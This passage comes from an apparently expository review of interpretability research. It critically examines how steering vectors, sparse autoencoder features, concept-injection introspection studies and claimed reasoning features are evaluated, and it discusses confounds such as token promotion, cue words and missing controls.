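Marks of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.5, and a zero for anything gives a score of 0.

Researchers can also measure how much steering changes the logits or probabilities of the concept's tokens, which picks up effects that counting words in the generated text would miss. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) points out that a token can become much more probable and still be too rare to appear in the samples.

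The logit lens doesn't even need a prompt. At its last step, a model rescales the residual stream and compares it with one vector for each token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step to the feature's direction d:

token scores = U · norm(d)

The rows of U are the token vectors, and norm is the rescaling. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that d would promote if it reached the end of the model unchanged. Todd and colleagues read words from their function vectors the same way.

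These measurements are less independent than they look. Arad and colleagues took each feature's 20 tokens from the logit lens, so their count shows whether steering with a feature produces the words that its own direction promotes. This is a reasonable test of steering, but a high count doesn't show that those words together express a concept.

### One word or a whole concept?

The correlation between steering strength and the share of words about a concept does not measure the size of the effect, even when it is high enough to look like strong support for the feature's label. Suppose a researcher steers with a supposed ocean feature at strengths 0, 1, 2 and 3, and 1%, 4%, 9% and 20% of the words in the text are about the ocean. The correlation is 0.96, and it would also be 0.96 if the shares were 0.1%, 0.4%, 0.9% and 2%.

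The larger problem is that a vector with no connection to the concept could produce much the same figures. A vector that only added 1.1 to the logit of the word "ocean" for each unit of strength would roughly triple the word's odds each time. If "ocean" starts with odds of 1 to 99, the odds become 3, 9 and 27 to 99. Strengths of 0, 1, 2 and 3 then give probabilities of 1%, 2.9%, 8.3% and 21.4%, which have a correlation of 0.93 with strength. Slightly uneven steps in the logit would reproduce the original figures exactly.

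Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out how such curves arise in general. They studied a simplified model in which a concept is just a set of tokens and the final step reads the steered activation directly. The steering vector is the average activation in contexts that belong to the concept minus the average in other contexts. Steering with strength α then changes the probability of each token z like this:

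new p(z) = p(z) · e^(αM(z)) / (the sum of the same expression over all tokens)

M(z) measures how much more probable z is in the concept's contexts than in the others. It is the average of ln p(z) over the first group minus the average over the second. With invented values of M, steering has these effects:

| Strength | "ocean" (M = 3) | "wave" (M = 2) | All other words (M = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
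| 0 | 1% | 4% | 95% |
| 1 | 14% | 20% | 66% |
| 2 | 56% | 30% | 13% |
| 3 | 83% | 16% | 1% |

A token becomes more probable as long as its M is above the current probability-weighted average. Steering keeps raising that average, so the probability of most tokens rises, peaks and then falls, as it does for "wave" here. Only the tokens with the highest M keep becoming more probable. The combined share of the two ocean words follows an S-shaped curve, from 5% to 34%, 87% and 99%. Someone who counted only "wave" would wrongly conclude that steering stops working after strength 2.

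In this theory, a concept is nothing more than its tokens, so the two readings of the ocean vector are the same. We should therefore expect a vector that shifts token probabilities to make concept words smoothly more frequent as steering strength increases, whether or not it does anything else.

Although real transformers have many layers between the steered activation and the output, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the logits approach the logit lens of the steering vector as the steering strength grows, whatever the prompt. At a strength of 200, the most probable tokens for a "joy" vector included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". Words produced this way reflect the vector and the model's final step, so they provide little evidence about how the layers in between use the feature.

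The theory also predicts that any steering makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text, and that this harm at first grows with the square of the steering strength. Tests on eleven models confirmed this. The concept's share of the output also mostly followed an S-shaped curve, except where punctuation became the most probable output. A fair test of what a feature does should use strengths at which the prompt still affects the output.

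### Telling the two readings apart

Several tests give different results for a vector that only promotes a word and one that carries a concept:

| Test | Vector that raises only "ocean" | Vector that carries the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Count synonyms | "Sea" and "tide" stay rare | They become more common |
| Block the word "ocean" | The text returns to its usual topic | The text describes open water in other words |
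| Prompt in French | "Ocean" appears in English, or nothing changes | "Océan" appears in normal French |
| Ask "Would this water taste salty?" | The answer stays the same | "Yes" becomes more likely |
| Run the task that the feature supposedly serves | Performance stays the same | Performance changes, more than on other tasks |

Evidence from generated words needs a comparison with random vectors of the same size, because adding any large vector to a model's activations can make it change topic, switch language or answer "yes" more often.

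Synonyms and translations are the weakest tests in the table because one vector can raise many logits at once. For a Gemma 2 feature whose top token is "contact", the logit lens in Arad and colleagues' study also lists "Kontakt", "kontak" and "contacto". Such a vector could make translations appear throughout a text without further processing by later layers. Translations are more informative if the model uses the right word for the language it is writing in.

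Long texts add a further complication because the words a model has already written become part of its input. If a vector only makes "ocean" appear in the first sentence, the following sentences may well mention sailors, salt and tides, just as they would if a user had typed the word. A judge would then give the text full marks for the concept. A researcher can avoid this with the question about salty water by scoring only the first word of the answer, since "yes" comes before any ocean word.

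The last test matters most for a localisation claim, because a feature that makes a model write "sum" and "plus" more often may not be involved in adding numbers. Similarly, a model can write about rhyme in text that doesn't rhyme.

### Coffee and coffins

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried informal versions of several of these tests in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. They were replicating work in which Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to find and steer features in one of its Claude models. Their replication used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and published autoencoders with more than 30,000 features per layer. A language model had labelled each feature from texts that activate it, so the labels had never been checked against what the features do to the output.

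For some features, the generated text matched the label. A layer 18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and steering with it changed the model's favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. Steering with another feature, labelled "lists and list-making processes", turned a description of photosynthesis into a labelled list. This list is better evidence than a count of the word "list", because the model did what the feature's label describes.

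A feature in layer 29 was also labelled "references to coffee", but it was active on the token "coff", including in "coffin". The researchers steered against it while the model completed a sentence about five people at a funeral who "lowered the". The model wrote about a coffin without steering, but used other words such as "casket" when steered. These words kept the meaning but not the spelling, so the synonym test rules out both a coffee concept and a coffin concept. Counting only "coffin" would have shown a drop to zero and wrongly suggested that the feature carried the concept of a coffin. Similarly, a "Morocco" feature affected words containing "mor", such as "morsel" and "morals".

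Other features had effects near their labels but not on them:

- A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at strength 1, and to tennis at strength 2.
- A feature for the effects of coffee on health produced coffee at strength 5 and a cup of hot tea at strengths 6 and 8.
- A feature for "pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin, at every strength tested.

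The tennis result may be due to chance, because Ronge and colleagues had the model pick words partly at random, with a fixed random seed. Steering at strength 1 could have made "tennis" more probable even though the model happened to pick "soccer". The probabilities of the two words would show whether it did. Chance is a less likely explanation for the robin, which appeared at three strengths.

These examples were selected, as the researchers acknowledge, so they don't show what share of features fail, but they show that a label and a few steered sentences can agree for the wrong reason. Three features in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", yet steering with them had different effects.

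### Features that respond to a word without producing it

Arad and colleagues explain such mismatches more systematically. They distinguish input features, which respond to words in the text, from output features, which make the model more likely to produce certain words. They measured both roles in 100 randomly chosen features from each layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models.

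The input score looks at the tokens on which a feature is most active, and is the share of them that also appear among its top 20 logit-lens tokens. For the output score, the researchers steered strongly with the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and found whichever of the 20 tokens ranked highest as the next word. They then calculated

P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) · probability

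output score = P with steering − P without steering

The vocabulary is so large that the first factor is close to 1 for any token the model is likely to generate. The output score is therefore close to the probability of the feature's best token under steering.

Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores were typical of the first half of the layers, and high output scores were typical of the last third. Features in the layers between tended to score low on both.

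One feature in layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is 0.000005. At medium strength, it led the model to write about a teacher. At high strength, the model did little except repeat the word "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A "hair" feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it led the model to write a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

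The "primary" feature doesn't make the model write "primary", but it does seem to carry information. Later layers apparently respond as if "primary" has just occurred, and predict what usually comes next. Similarly, steering with the "contact" feature mentioned above makes the model write "lenses". Scoring features by their own top words would wrongly suggest that the "primary" feature carries no information.

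Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.9 raised the average number of logit-lens tokens per text from 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Removing the same number of features at random made no clear difference. Some of the increase follows from the method itself, because the filter and the count both depend on whether steering promotes the same 20 tokens.

The judge's scores on AXBENCH are a more independent check. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement on it, but they are comparing their filtered features with scores published by Wu and colleagues. In Arad and colleagues' own runs, filtering raised the score by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 of the larger model (from 0.293 to 0.546) and 1.2 in layer 31 (from 0.387 to 0.470). The filtered averages also appear to leave out concepts whose features failed the filter, while the scores of rival methods cover all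 concepts.

Choosing features by output score makes sense for controlling a model, but it biases a search for where a concept is located. Features with high output scores are mostly in late layers, where little processing remains before a direction is converted into word scores. It is also easiest in these layers for a vector to produce the right words without carrying the concept.

### Detecting a concept and steering towards it

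A feature that carries a concept should presumably be active when the concept is present and should produce the concept in the model's output when a researcher amplifies the feature. Wu and colleagues built AXBENCH to test these two properties separately. They took lists of 500 concepts from the labels of sparse autoencoder features in two layers of each of the same two Gemma models. A language model wrote texts with and without each concept, including some that used related words in a different sense.

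They measured detection as the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing. Steering scores are the judge's, from 0 to 2. The averages were:

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Direction trained for both purposes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
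| Autoencoder feature with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Direction of a probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts, without using the model | 0.914 | Not applicable |

The probe and the average difference detected concepts equally well, but the average difference had more than twice the probe's steering score. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detect the concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. A method's success at detection is therefore poor evidence that it will steer well, and vice versa.

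Two rows show the limits of these measurements. A classifier that only counts words, without access to the model's activations, detected the concepts almost as well as the best methods, so most of these concepts must have been recognisable from vocabulary alone. Wu and colleagues note that the feature labels often describe individual tokens and miss more abstract ideas, and that texts written by a language model contain statistical giveaways. The highest steering score came from asking the model to include the concept, which involves no claim about where the model represents it. A high concept score shows that a method controls the text, but a researcher needs other evidence to connect that control to a particular feature.

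The best direction for detecting a concept may not be the best one for steering. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, September 2026) compared ways to build a feature for a concept chosen in advance, such as gender or the language of a text. One method averages the difference in activations between "she" and "he" in the same sentence. Another averages the difference in gradients, which measure how the model's error on each word would change if its activations or weights changed slightly. Across 15 tasks and ten models, methods based on activations were best at detecting the concept, and methods based on gradients were best at changing the output. Averaging activation gradients had about twice the effect of averaging activations, even though both add a vector to the same residual stream.

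The earlier two-coordinate example of dormant pathways shows how this can happen. The activation is (1, 0) when the concept is present and (−1, 0) when it is absent, and the output depends only on the second coordinate. The difference in activations, (2, 0), detects the concept perfectly but has no effect on the output. The gradient, (0, 1), changes the output but cannot detect the concept, because the second coordinate is always 0.

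Timing is also part of the explanation. The activations before a pronoun are the same whether "she" or "he" follows, so the activation method has to use activations from after the pronoun, whereas steering has to change them before it. But timing probably doesn't explain everything, because when Drechsel and Herbold chose autoencoder features from activations before the pronoun or other target word, the average effect rose only from 0.050 to 0.075, still far below the average for the gradient methods.

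Drechsel and Herbold measure steering by the change in the target word's probability, counting only interventions that leave general language modelling almost intact. The gradient methods build the direction from that same probability, so their advantage on this measure is not surprising. Drechsel and Herbold also point out that they scored only the next word. A vector that raises the probability of "she" at one position could score very well without changing whom the rest of the text is about.

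### When internal features change but the text does not

The opposite failure also occurs. In *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier at every layer to recognise a concept. They then pushed the activations along each classifier's direction until the classifier gave a 99.9% probability that the concept was present. Finally, they used a sparse autoencoder to find the active features in the last layer, and a language model to select those whose labels concerned the concept.

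Steering towards "music" raised the share of active features related to music from 0% to 14.74%, but the text didn't mention music before or after. Steering towards "service" raised the share from 4.41% to 15.91%, but the text already mentioned service and hardly changed. A researcher who looked only at the text would have concluded that steering did nothing.

Gao and colleagues see these cases as successful changes to the model's concepts that don't show in the output. That is possible, but the rise in music features may show only that the added vector was still present in the last layer. They added the music direction at every layer, so some of it was bound to be there, and an autoencoder with music features would detect it. To show that the model used the vector, they would need an effect that the vector doesn't produce directly, such as a change in the model's answers to questions about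 the scene. Running the same procedure with random vectors of equal size would show how many music features become active by accident.

### Naming an injected concept

Some researchers ask the model itself what a vector stands for. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added concept vectors to the activations of Claude models and asked the models whether they detected an injected "thought" and what it was about. The best models detected and named about 20% of the concepts, with almost no false alarms.

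When a model names a concept correctly, it may have detected a change in its activations and recognised the concept, or the vector may simply have made the concept's name more likely when the model had to fill in a word. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) makes the same point about "bread", which a model can be expected to output when a bread direction is added in a late layer. The study therefore scores detection and naming separately. To test naming alone, it starts the model's reply with a statement that the model has detected a thought, so the model only has to fill in the name.

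Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that the second source explains most correct names. They injected 821 concepts into two very large open models, one Qwen and one Llama. Across layers, Qwen reported an injection in up to 54% of coherent replies but named the right concept in at most 14%. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". If the model recognised part of the content, we would expect its wrong guesses to be related to the injected concept, but they were not.

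The same study found other conditions that affected detection and naming differently. Putting the concept's name into the conversation beforehand raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. Correct naming also fell sharply when the researchers stopped steering before the reply began. This could happen because the vector promotes the concept's name, or because the model recognises the concept only while answering. The detection results are also confounded, because in many layers Qwen said "yes" just as often when asked whether *another* model had received an injection.

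A direct control is to inject the same vector and ask for a word without mentioning injected thoughts. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues did this in *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), asking models that handle both images and text for the first word that came to mind. Gemma-3-27B named the concept in 3.3% of these trials, compared with 31.3% when asked about injected thoughts. It therefore seems unlikely that this model succeeded only because the vector made the word more likely, although the control used only one alternative question. By contrast, Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of injections but named only 3.3% of the concepts, fewer than the 8.7% it named in the control.

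Even Gemma's reports were unreliable. The models also had to say what they saw in an image, which was plain grey in the main test. As the injection became stronger, the share of trials in which Gemma listed the concept as visible rose from 0% to 51%. We would expect this if the injection promoted a word, because the word would appear in whichever blank the model had to fill.

Naming accuracy also needs to be corrected for how often the model gives the same answer when other concepts are injected. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a Qwen model named "programming" correctly in 99.7% of the trials that injected it, but also gave that answer in 43% of the trials that injected something else. It named "love" correctly in only 38.9% of trials, but gave that answer 8.1 times as often when love was injected as when it was not, which is better evidence of recognition.

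In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept vector at one of ten positions in a text, or nowhere, and asked the model for the position rather than the concept's name. There is no obvious reason why a vector for "ocean" would make the answer "6" more likely. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters gave the right position in 44% to 66% of trials, compared with 10% for guessing. Random vectors of equal size gave results below chance, so a disturbance of that size was not enough by itself for the models to locate it. The 44% to 66% rates are for favourable cases, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that the models located best.

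A model may still need very little access to its own computation to find the position. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, trained a linear probe to identify which of nine sentences had received an injection. In a network with random weights, the probe was right 37% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. After a small part of the training, it reached 98% while the model's own answers were still at chance. An injection evidently leaves a trace that is easy to read, and a model can learn to report that trace alone. Asking for the position therefore avoids the problem of promoted names, but a correct answer gives no evidence about whether the injected direction carries the concept.

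## Input words that imitate a task feature

A feature can get the wrong label because of the words a model reads as well as the words it writes. If texts involving a task nearly always contain certain words, a feature that responds only to those words will be active on these texts and inactive on others, as a task feature would be.

Reasoning is a good test case for this problem. Many recent models write a step-by-step reasoning trace before they answer, and several groups have reported sparse autoencoder features that they believe take part in the reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) started with more than a thousand candidate features in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* and found none that met their criteria.

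### Reasoning traces and ordinary text

Researchers usually find such features by contrastive selection: they run a model on texts with and without reasoning, and pick the features whose activity differs most. Ma and colleagues took traces from two datasets, one of hard mathematics problems and one of general questions. Their ordinary text came from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and papers. They cut every text to 64 tokens, recorded each feature's highest activation in each text, and ranked the features by Cohen's d:

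d = (mean on reasoning texts − mean on other texts) / pooled standard deviation

They kept the top 100 features for each configuration (a combination of model, layer and dataset). In the 14 main configurations, the average d of these features ranged from 0.675 to 1.043, a medium to large effect.

A single word can produce a difference of this size. Suppose a feature detects only the word "wait", with an activation of 10 on texts that contain it and 0 on all others, and that the word appears in 40% of reasoning traces and 2% of ordinary texts. The mean activations are 4 and 0.2, and the pooled standard deviation is about 3.6, so d is about 1.05. This feature would rank above the average candidate in every main configuration.

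"Wait", "but" and "let" are all common in traces, which also differ from the Pile in many other ways. For example, a model wrote them, often in the first person, in reply to a set question. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) reports the same difficulty with features ranked by differences in mean activation. One of its most discriminating features activated on "think", "remember" and "must", but also on common function words, and the paper does not claim that these features cause reasoning.

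The choice of traces also affects which features are selected. A general reasoning feature should make the top 100 whichever dataset the researchers use. In the two Gemma 3 models that Ma and colleagues studied, the top-100 lists for mathematics and for general questions shared between 11 and 32 features, depending on the model and layer. This overlap is above chance, since two random lists would share fewer than one feature on average, but most candidates appear on only one list. Cutting texts to 64 tokens probably also favoured features for the way traces begin, such as restating the question and announcing a plan, over features for the doubt and self-correction that tend to come later.

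### Adding a few words to ordinary text

Ma and colleagues call something a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

- Reasoning specificity: it is reliably active on text that involves reasoning, and much less active on other text.
- Non-spurious correlation: it is not active on other text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning traces.
- Semantic invariance: it stays about as active when a paraphrase changes the vocabulary and style but keeps the reasoning.

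All three criteria concern when a feature is active, so the model might not use a feature that meets them. The same is true of anything a probe detects.

Contrastive selection deals with the first criterion. To test the second, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which each feature was most active in the traces and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. Some versions put three tokens at the start, spread them through the text or substituted them for random words. Others inserted typical sequences of two or three tokens. The researchers compared 500 texts with insertions and 500 without, and classified each feature by the largest effect that any of eight methods produced. Adding up their results for the 14 main configurations gives:

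| Effect of the best insertion | Cohen's d | Share of 1,400 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Negligible | Below 0.2 | 26% |

The share of candidates that responded at all ranged from 45% to 90% in these configurations. It ranged from 43% to 96% across all 22 configurations, which include three more models and two other ways of ranking features.

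Taking the best of eight methods inflates the results only slightly. With 500 texts on each side, a feature that did not respond to the inserted words would reach a d of 0.2 by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons. A bigger weakness is that Ma and colleagues describe no comparison with other inserted words. Inserting any three words at the start of a passage may change the activation of many features. A matched control would insert equally rare words on which the feature is normally inactive.

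A small response is also compatible with a genuine feature. The word "wait" is some evidence that a writer is about to change course, so a feature for backtracking might reasonably become a little more active when it appears. It is therefore useful to know how much of the activity on real reasoning the insertions reproduce. Ma and colleagues give figures for one layer of the larger Gemma 3 model:

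| Activation | Ordinary text | With insertions | Reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean across features | 417 | 550 | 558 |
| Median across features | 26 | 69 | 144 |

The insertions close 94% of the gap between ordinary text and reasoning when measured by the mean, but only 36% when measured by the median. The median better represents the typical candidate because a few very active features dominate the mean. This layer also had the largest share of unresponsive features on the mathematics traces, so the insertions probably reproduce more of the activity in other layers.

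### Counterexamples written to order

Ma and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to look for counterexamples for the features that did not respond to inserted tokens. They took up to 20 such features from each main configuration, 248 in all. They gave Gemini each feature's top tokens and some traces that activated it, and Gemini proposed a pattern that the feature might be detecting. It then wrote non-reasoning passages that fit the pattern, and paraphrases of the traces that kept the reasoning but avoided the pattern.

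Suppose a feature's highest activation on the original traces is 600. A passage without reasoning counts as a false positive if it activates the feature above 300, half of that maximum. A paraphrase counts as a false negative if the feature stays below 30. Gemini wrote five candidates of each kind per round and stopped once it had three successes of each, or after ten rounds. It then gave a final verdict on the feature.

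None of the 248 features passed, and Gemini's verdict was high-confidence for 236 of them. None of the 126 features from the other eight configurations passed either.

Some of the counterexamples are convincing. One feature in the smaller Gemma 3 model appears to detect a phrase. It was active on the word "I" in "First, I need to", and it responded as strongly in text about unlocking a front door as in text about solving a sum. When Gemini rewrote a problem about marbles as "The sum of 7 and 2 is 9", keeping the steps intact, the feature was almost inactive.

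Other examples are more debatable. One supposed example of text without reasoning describes someone working out which board of a bookshelf goes at the bottom by looking for the pre-drilled holes. Another describes how to check whether a car's tyres need air. Most people would call both of these practical reasoning. Some of the paraphrases have the opposite fault, because they lose the reasoning in the original. One trace contained a plan for an answer about the ethics of AI, but its paraphrase is a plain statement that the risks are greatest during data collection. A genuine planning feature should be inactive on the paraphrase, since it no longer contains a plan.

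### Could a genuine feature have passed?

Because the search continues until it succeeds, even a very good feature is likely to fail. Suppose only one in ten of Gemini's attempts to produce a false positive or a false negative works. Ten rounds allow 50 attempts of each kind. The chance of at least three successes in 50 is 89%, so the chance of finding enough of both for the feature to fail is about 79%.

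However, most features failed much more easily than that. Ma and colleagues give the number of rounds for 153 features, and 75% of them needed no more than two. The imaginary feature above would have about a 0.5% chance of failing that quickly. The stopping rule therefore matters mainly for the remaining quarter, including three features that lasted all ten rounds and still did not count as genuine.

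The main gap in the design is that neither the main experiments nor the appendices include a positive control, meaning a feature already known to be genuine. By the formula used earlier for Quirke's 32 failed transfers, 0 out of 248 would put an upper bound of about 1.5% on the share of genuine features. But that calculation assumes a genuine feature would pass, which nobody has shown.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closest to supplying a suitable feature in *Beyond Token Scale*. Their sparse autoencoders process the average activation over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens, whereas ordinary ones process the activation at one token at a time. In a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, they looked for a feature for each of five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking, and fixed their choices before the final test. They then tested the features on passages that kept the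 reasoning without the usual cue words, and on passages that kept the cue words without the reasoning. For backtracking, where "wait" is a cue word, "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" is an example of the first kind of passage and "Please wait by the entrance" is an example of the second.

Without the cue words, the backtracking feature from one of these autoencoders still detected 66% of the passages, while features from two token-level autoencoders detected less than 5%. The activations therefore contain information about backtracking that doesn't depend on the usual words, and one feature can capture much of it. Ma and colleagues' candidates may have failed more because of how people train autoencoders and choose features than because of what the model represents.

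The new feature also tended not to respond to passages that had only the cue words, but averaging over a long passage makes this easier by diluting the effect of any single word. Dilution cannot explain how the feature detects backtracking when the words are absent. However, Wang and colleagues did not search for counterexamples aimed at this feature. It already misses a third of the backtracking passages without cue words, so it would probably fail Ma and colleagues' third criterion as well. If the best available candidate fails, the criterion may be too strict to distinguish a good but imperfect feature from a word detector.

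### The case for reasoning features

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) argue in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* that reasoning features exist and that amplifying them improves a model's answers. They do not address the tests above, although one of the autoencoders that Ma and colleagues used was theirs. That autoencoder was trained on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to write reasoning traces.

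They began with words on purpose. They compared traces by the model DeepSeek-R1 with reference solutions to the same problems, which controls for topic much better than the Pile does. From the words that were more common in the traces, they chose ten associated with uncertainty, exploration and reflection. Each feature then received a score:

score = (share of activity near the ten words) · H^0.7 − (share of activity elsewhere)

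The shares are the feature's average activation divided by the total for all features. H measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words, from 0 if it responds to only one to 1 if it responds equally to all. A feature that is equally active around two of the words has an H of 0.30 and keeps 43% of the first term. The score screens out detectors for a single word, but a detector for all ten words would score very high. Galichin and colleagues inspected the top 200 features by hand and kept 46.

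Ma and colleagues instead used Cohen's d to choose their candidates from this autoencoder, so their results do not directly refute the 46. But a method that favours features active near certain words is likely to select features that respond when someone inserts those words.

The strongest evidence that the 46 features do more than detect words comes from comparing models. If they only detected words, an autoencoder trained on the original Llama model should find them too, because that model also processes "wait" and "perhaps". Galichin and colleagues trained one on ordinary text and found none of the 46. When they trained it further on reasoning traces, still using the original model, it had 4% of them. When they combined the traces with the reasoning model, 51% to 60% of them appeared. Learning to reason seems to have changed how the model represents these passages.

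However, the 46 features came from an autoencoder trained on the reasoning model with reasoning traces, so the last condition was bound to resemble the original most closely. Features counted as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, but further training can rotate a feature's direction without changing its role. It would help to know how many features unrelated to reasoning show the same pattern.

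The steering results are less persuasive. Galichin and colleagues first tried all 46 features on 500 mathematics problems. They then tested the nine that helped most, and one that shortened the traces, on those problems and two other sets. The largest gain was from 53.3% to 66.7% on AIME, an American mathematics competition, but AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain is four problems. They compared the steered model with the unsteered one, not with a model steered equally hard along random directions.

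A gain could also come from the words alone. If steering makes a model write "wait" more often, the model may go back and check its work because checking usually follows "wait" in its training data. The feature would then improve reasoning without representing it, much as a vector that promotes "ocean" can lead to a text about sailing. Longer traces don't fully explain the gains, though, since the feature with the largest gain on AIME made traces slightly shorter.

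Ma and colleagues ran a small steering experiment of their own, with the three top-ranked features in one layer of the larger Gemma 3 model:

| Accuracy | AIME | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| Feature 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Feature 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Feature 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The paper's abstract describes these changes as "minimal", but a fall from 37.9% to 13.6% seems large. GPQA questions have four options, so 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing. The steered model probably often failed to give a usable answer. In that case the result is weak evidence about reasoning, but it does show that the steering was strong enough to disrupt the model.

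Other researchers have also tested such features by intervening on them. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) first keeps features that promote the keywords of a reasoning strategy, then ranks them by how well they control the model. It reports that redirecting models whose reasoning had gone wrong raised accuracy by 7 percentage points. The method is useful for control, but its first step again selects features by the words they promote.

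In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein moved a small set of features from runs with step-by-step reasoning into runs without it, which made the answer more probable. This is closer to the evidence a localisation claim needs, because it measures the effect on the answer rather than on the style of the text. As with the heads that Quirke moved, the value of this evidence depends on what happens when researchers move features that should not help.

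### Why sparse coding might keep the cue

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why a sparse autoencoder might pick out a cue such as "wait" even if the model represents the reasoning too. They describe the activation on a reasoning trace as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is the direction of the cue, which is the same in every trace, and a is its strength. The random vector g represents everything that varies between traces, such as the wording and the order of the steps, and b is the strength of this varied part. The vector g has an expected squared length of 1 and spreads evenly over k − 1 other directions, v₂ to v_k. All the directions, including v₁, are at right angles to each other.

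To be generous to the autoencoder, they assume that its dictionary already contains all k directions. It only has to choose the coefficients z₁ to z_k that minimise

‖h − (z₁v₁ + … + z_kv_k)‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |z_k|)

The second term is the same penalty that the Lasso uses. It moves every coefficient towards zero by λ/2, and any that would have been smaller than λ/2 becomes exactly zero. A cue stronger than this threshold keeps a coefficient of a − λ/2. For the varied part, the theorem gives an upper bound on what survives:

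expected value of (z₂² + … + z_k²) ≤ b²·Ψ(u)

Ψ(u) = √(2/π)·exp(−u²/2)/u, where u = λ√(k−1)/(2b)

The varied part has a total expected squared size of b², so Ψ(u) limits the fraction that the autoencoder keeps. Here u is the threshold, λ/2, measured in standard deviations of a single coefficient. As the number of directions grows, the same total is spread more thinly, so fewer coefficients reach the threshold.

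Take λ/b = 0.4 and a cue as strong as the varied part, so that a = b:

| Number of varied directions (k − 1) | u | Varied part kept | Cue kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | At most 5.4% | 64% |
| 400 | 4 | Less than 0.01% | 64% |

The cue's coefficient falls from b to 0.8b, so 64% of its squared size remains no matter how many ways the rest can vary. The bound is also fairly loose, since the exact figure for the varied part is about 1.2% for 100 directions.

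Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for autoencoders that keep only the K largest coefficients. With K = 5 and 1,000 varied directions, at most 8.6% of the varied part remains.

The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't require v₁ to be a word. If every backtracking passage put the model into some common state, such as "the last step was wrong", that state would also be a stable direction, and the autoencoder would keep it for the same reason. The theorem favours words over reasoning only if reasoning has no stable component, which is what the experiments are supposed to test. Real traces are also unlikely to vary evenly in all directions, and a trained autoencoder can devote some of its thousands of features to common kinds of content. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their tests, which seems the right way to treat it.

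### Concepts that occur together in training data

The theorem takes the dictionary as given. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied autoencoders that learn their dictionary from data in which two concepts tend to occur together. They generated sentences from a set of grammar rules and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). This let them gradually increase the correlation between two concepts, for example by making positive sentences more likely to be about science. They trained several kinds of autoencoder on the activations of two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

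The activity of most features predicted only one concept, so by that measure the features looked well separated. But a single concept was usually spread over many features, and a classifier generally needed about ten of them before its accuracy stopped improving. If the sentiment of such simple sentences takes ten features, expecting one feature to cover reasoning may be unrealistic. Ma and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out reasoning spread over many features.

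Steering gave a different picture of the separation. For each value of each concept, such as "positive" or "science", Mueller and colleagues set the most closely correlated feature to five times its highest normal activation. They used a probe in the last layer to measure how the log-odds of every value changed, and calculated

selectivity = |change in the target value| / sum of |changes in the values of other concepts|

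The averages for three kinds of autoencoder were:

| Model and autoencoder | Correlation of 0.1 in training data | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, standard | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Pythia, keeps the K largest | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Pythia, trained on differences between sentences | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Gemma, standard | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Gemma, keeps the K largest | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Gemma, trained on differences between sentences | 0.37 | 0.36 |

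Every average is below 1, so the side effects together typically outweighed the intended effect. This is partly because the side effects are summed over many values. For "positive", the sum covers eight values of other concepts, so a selectivity of 0.25 means that the average side effect is half as large as the intended one, which is still far from specific.

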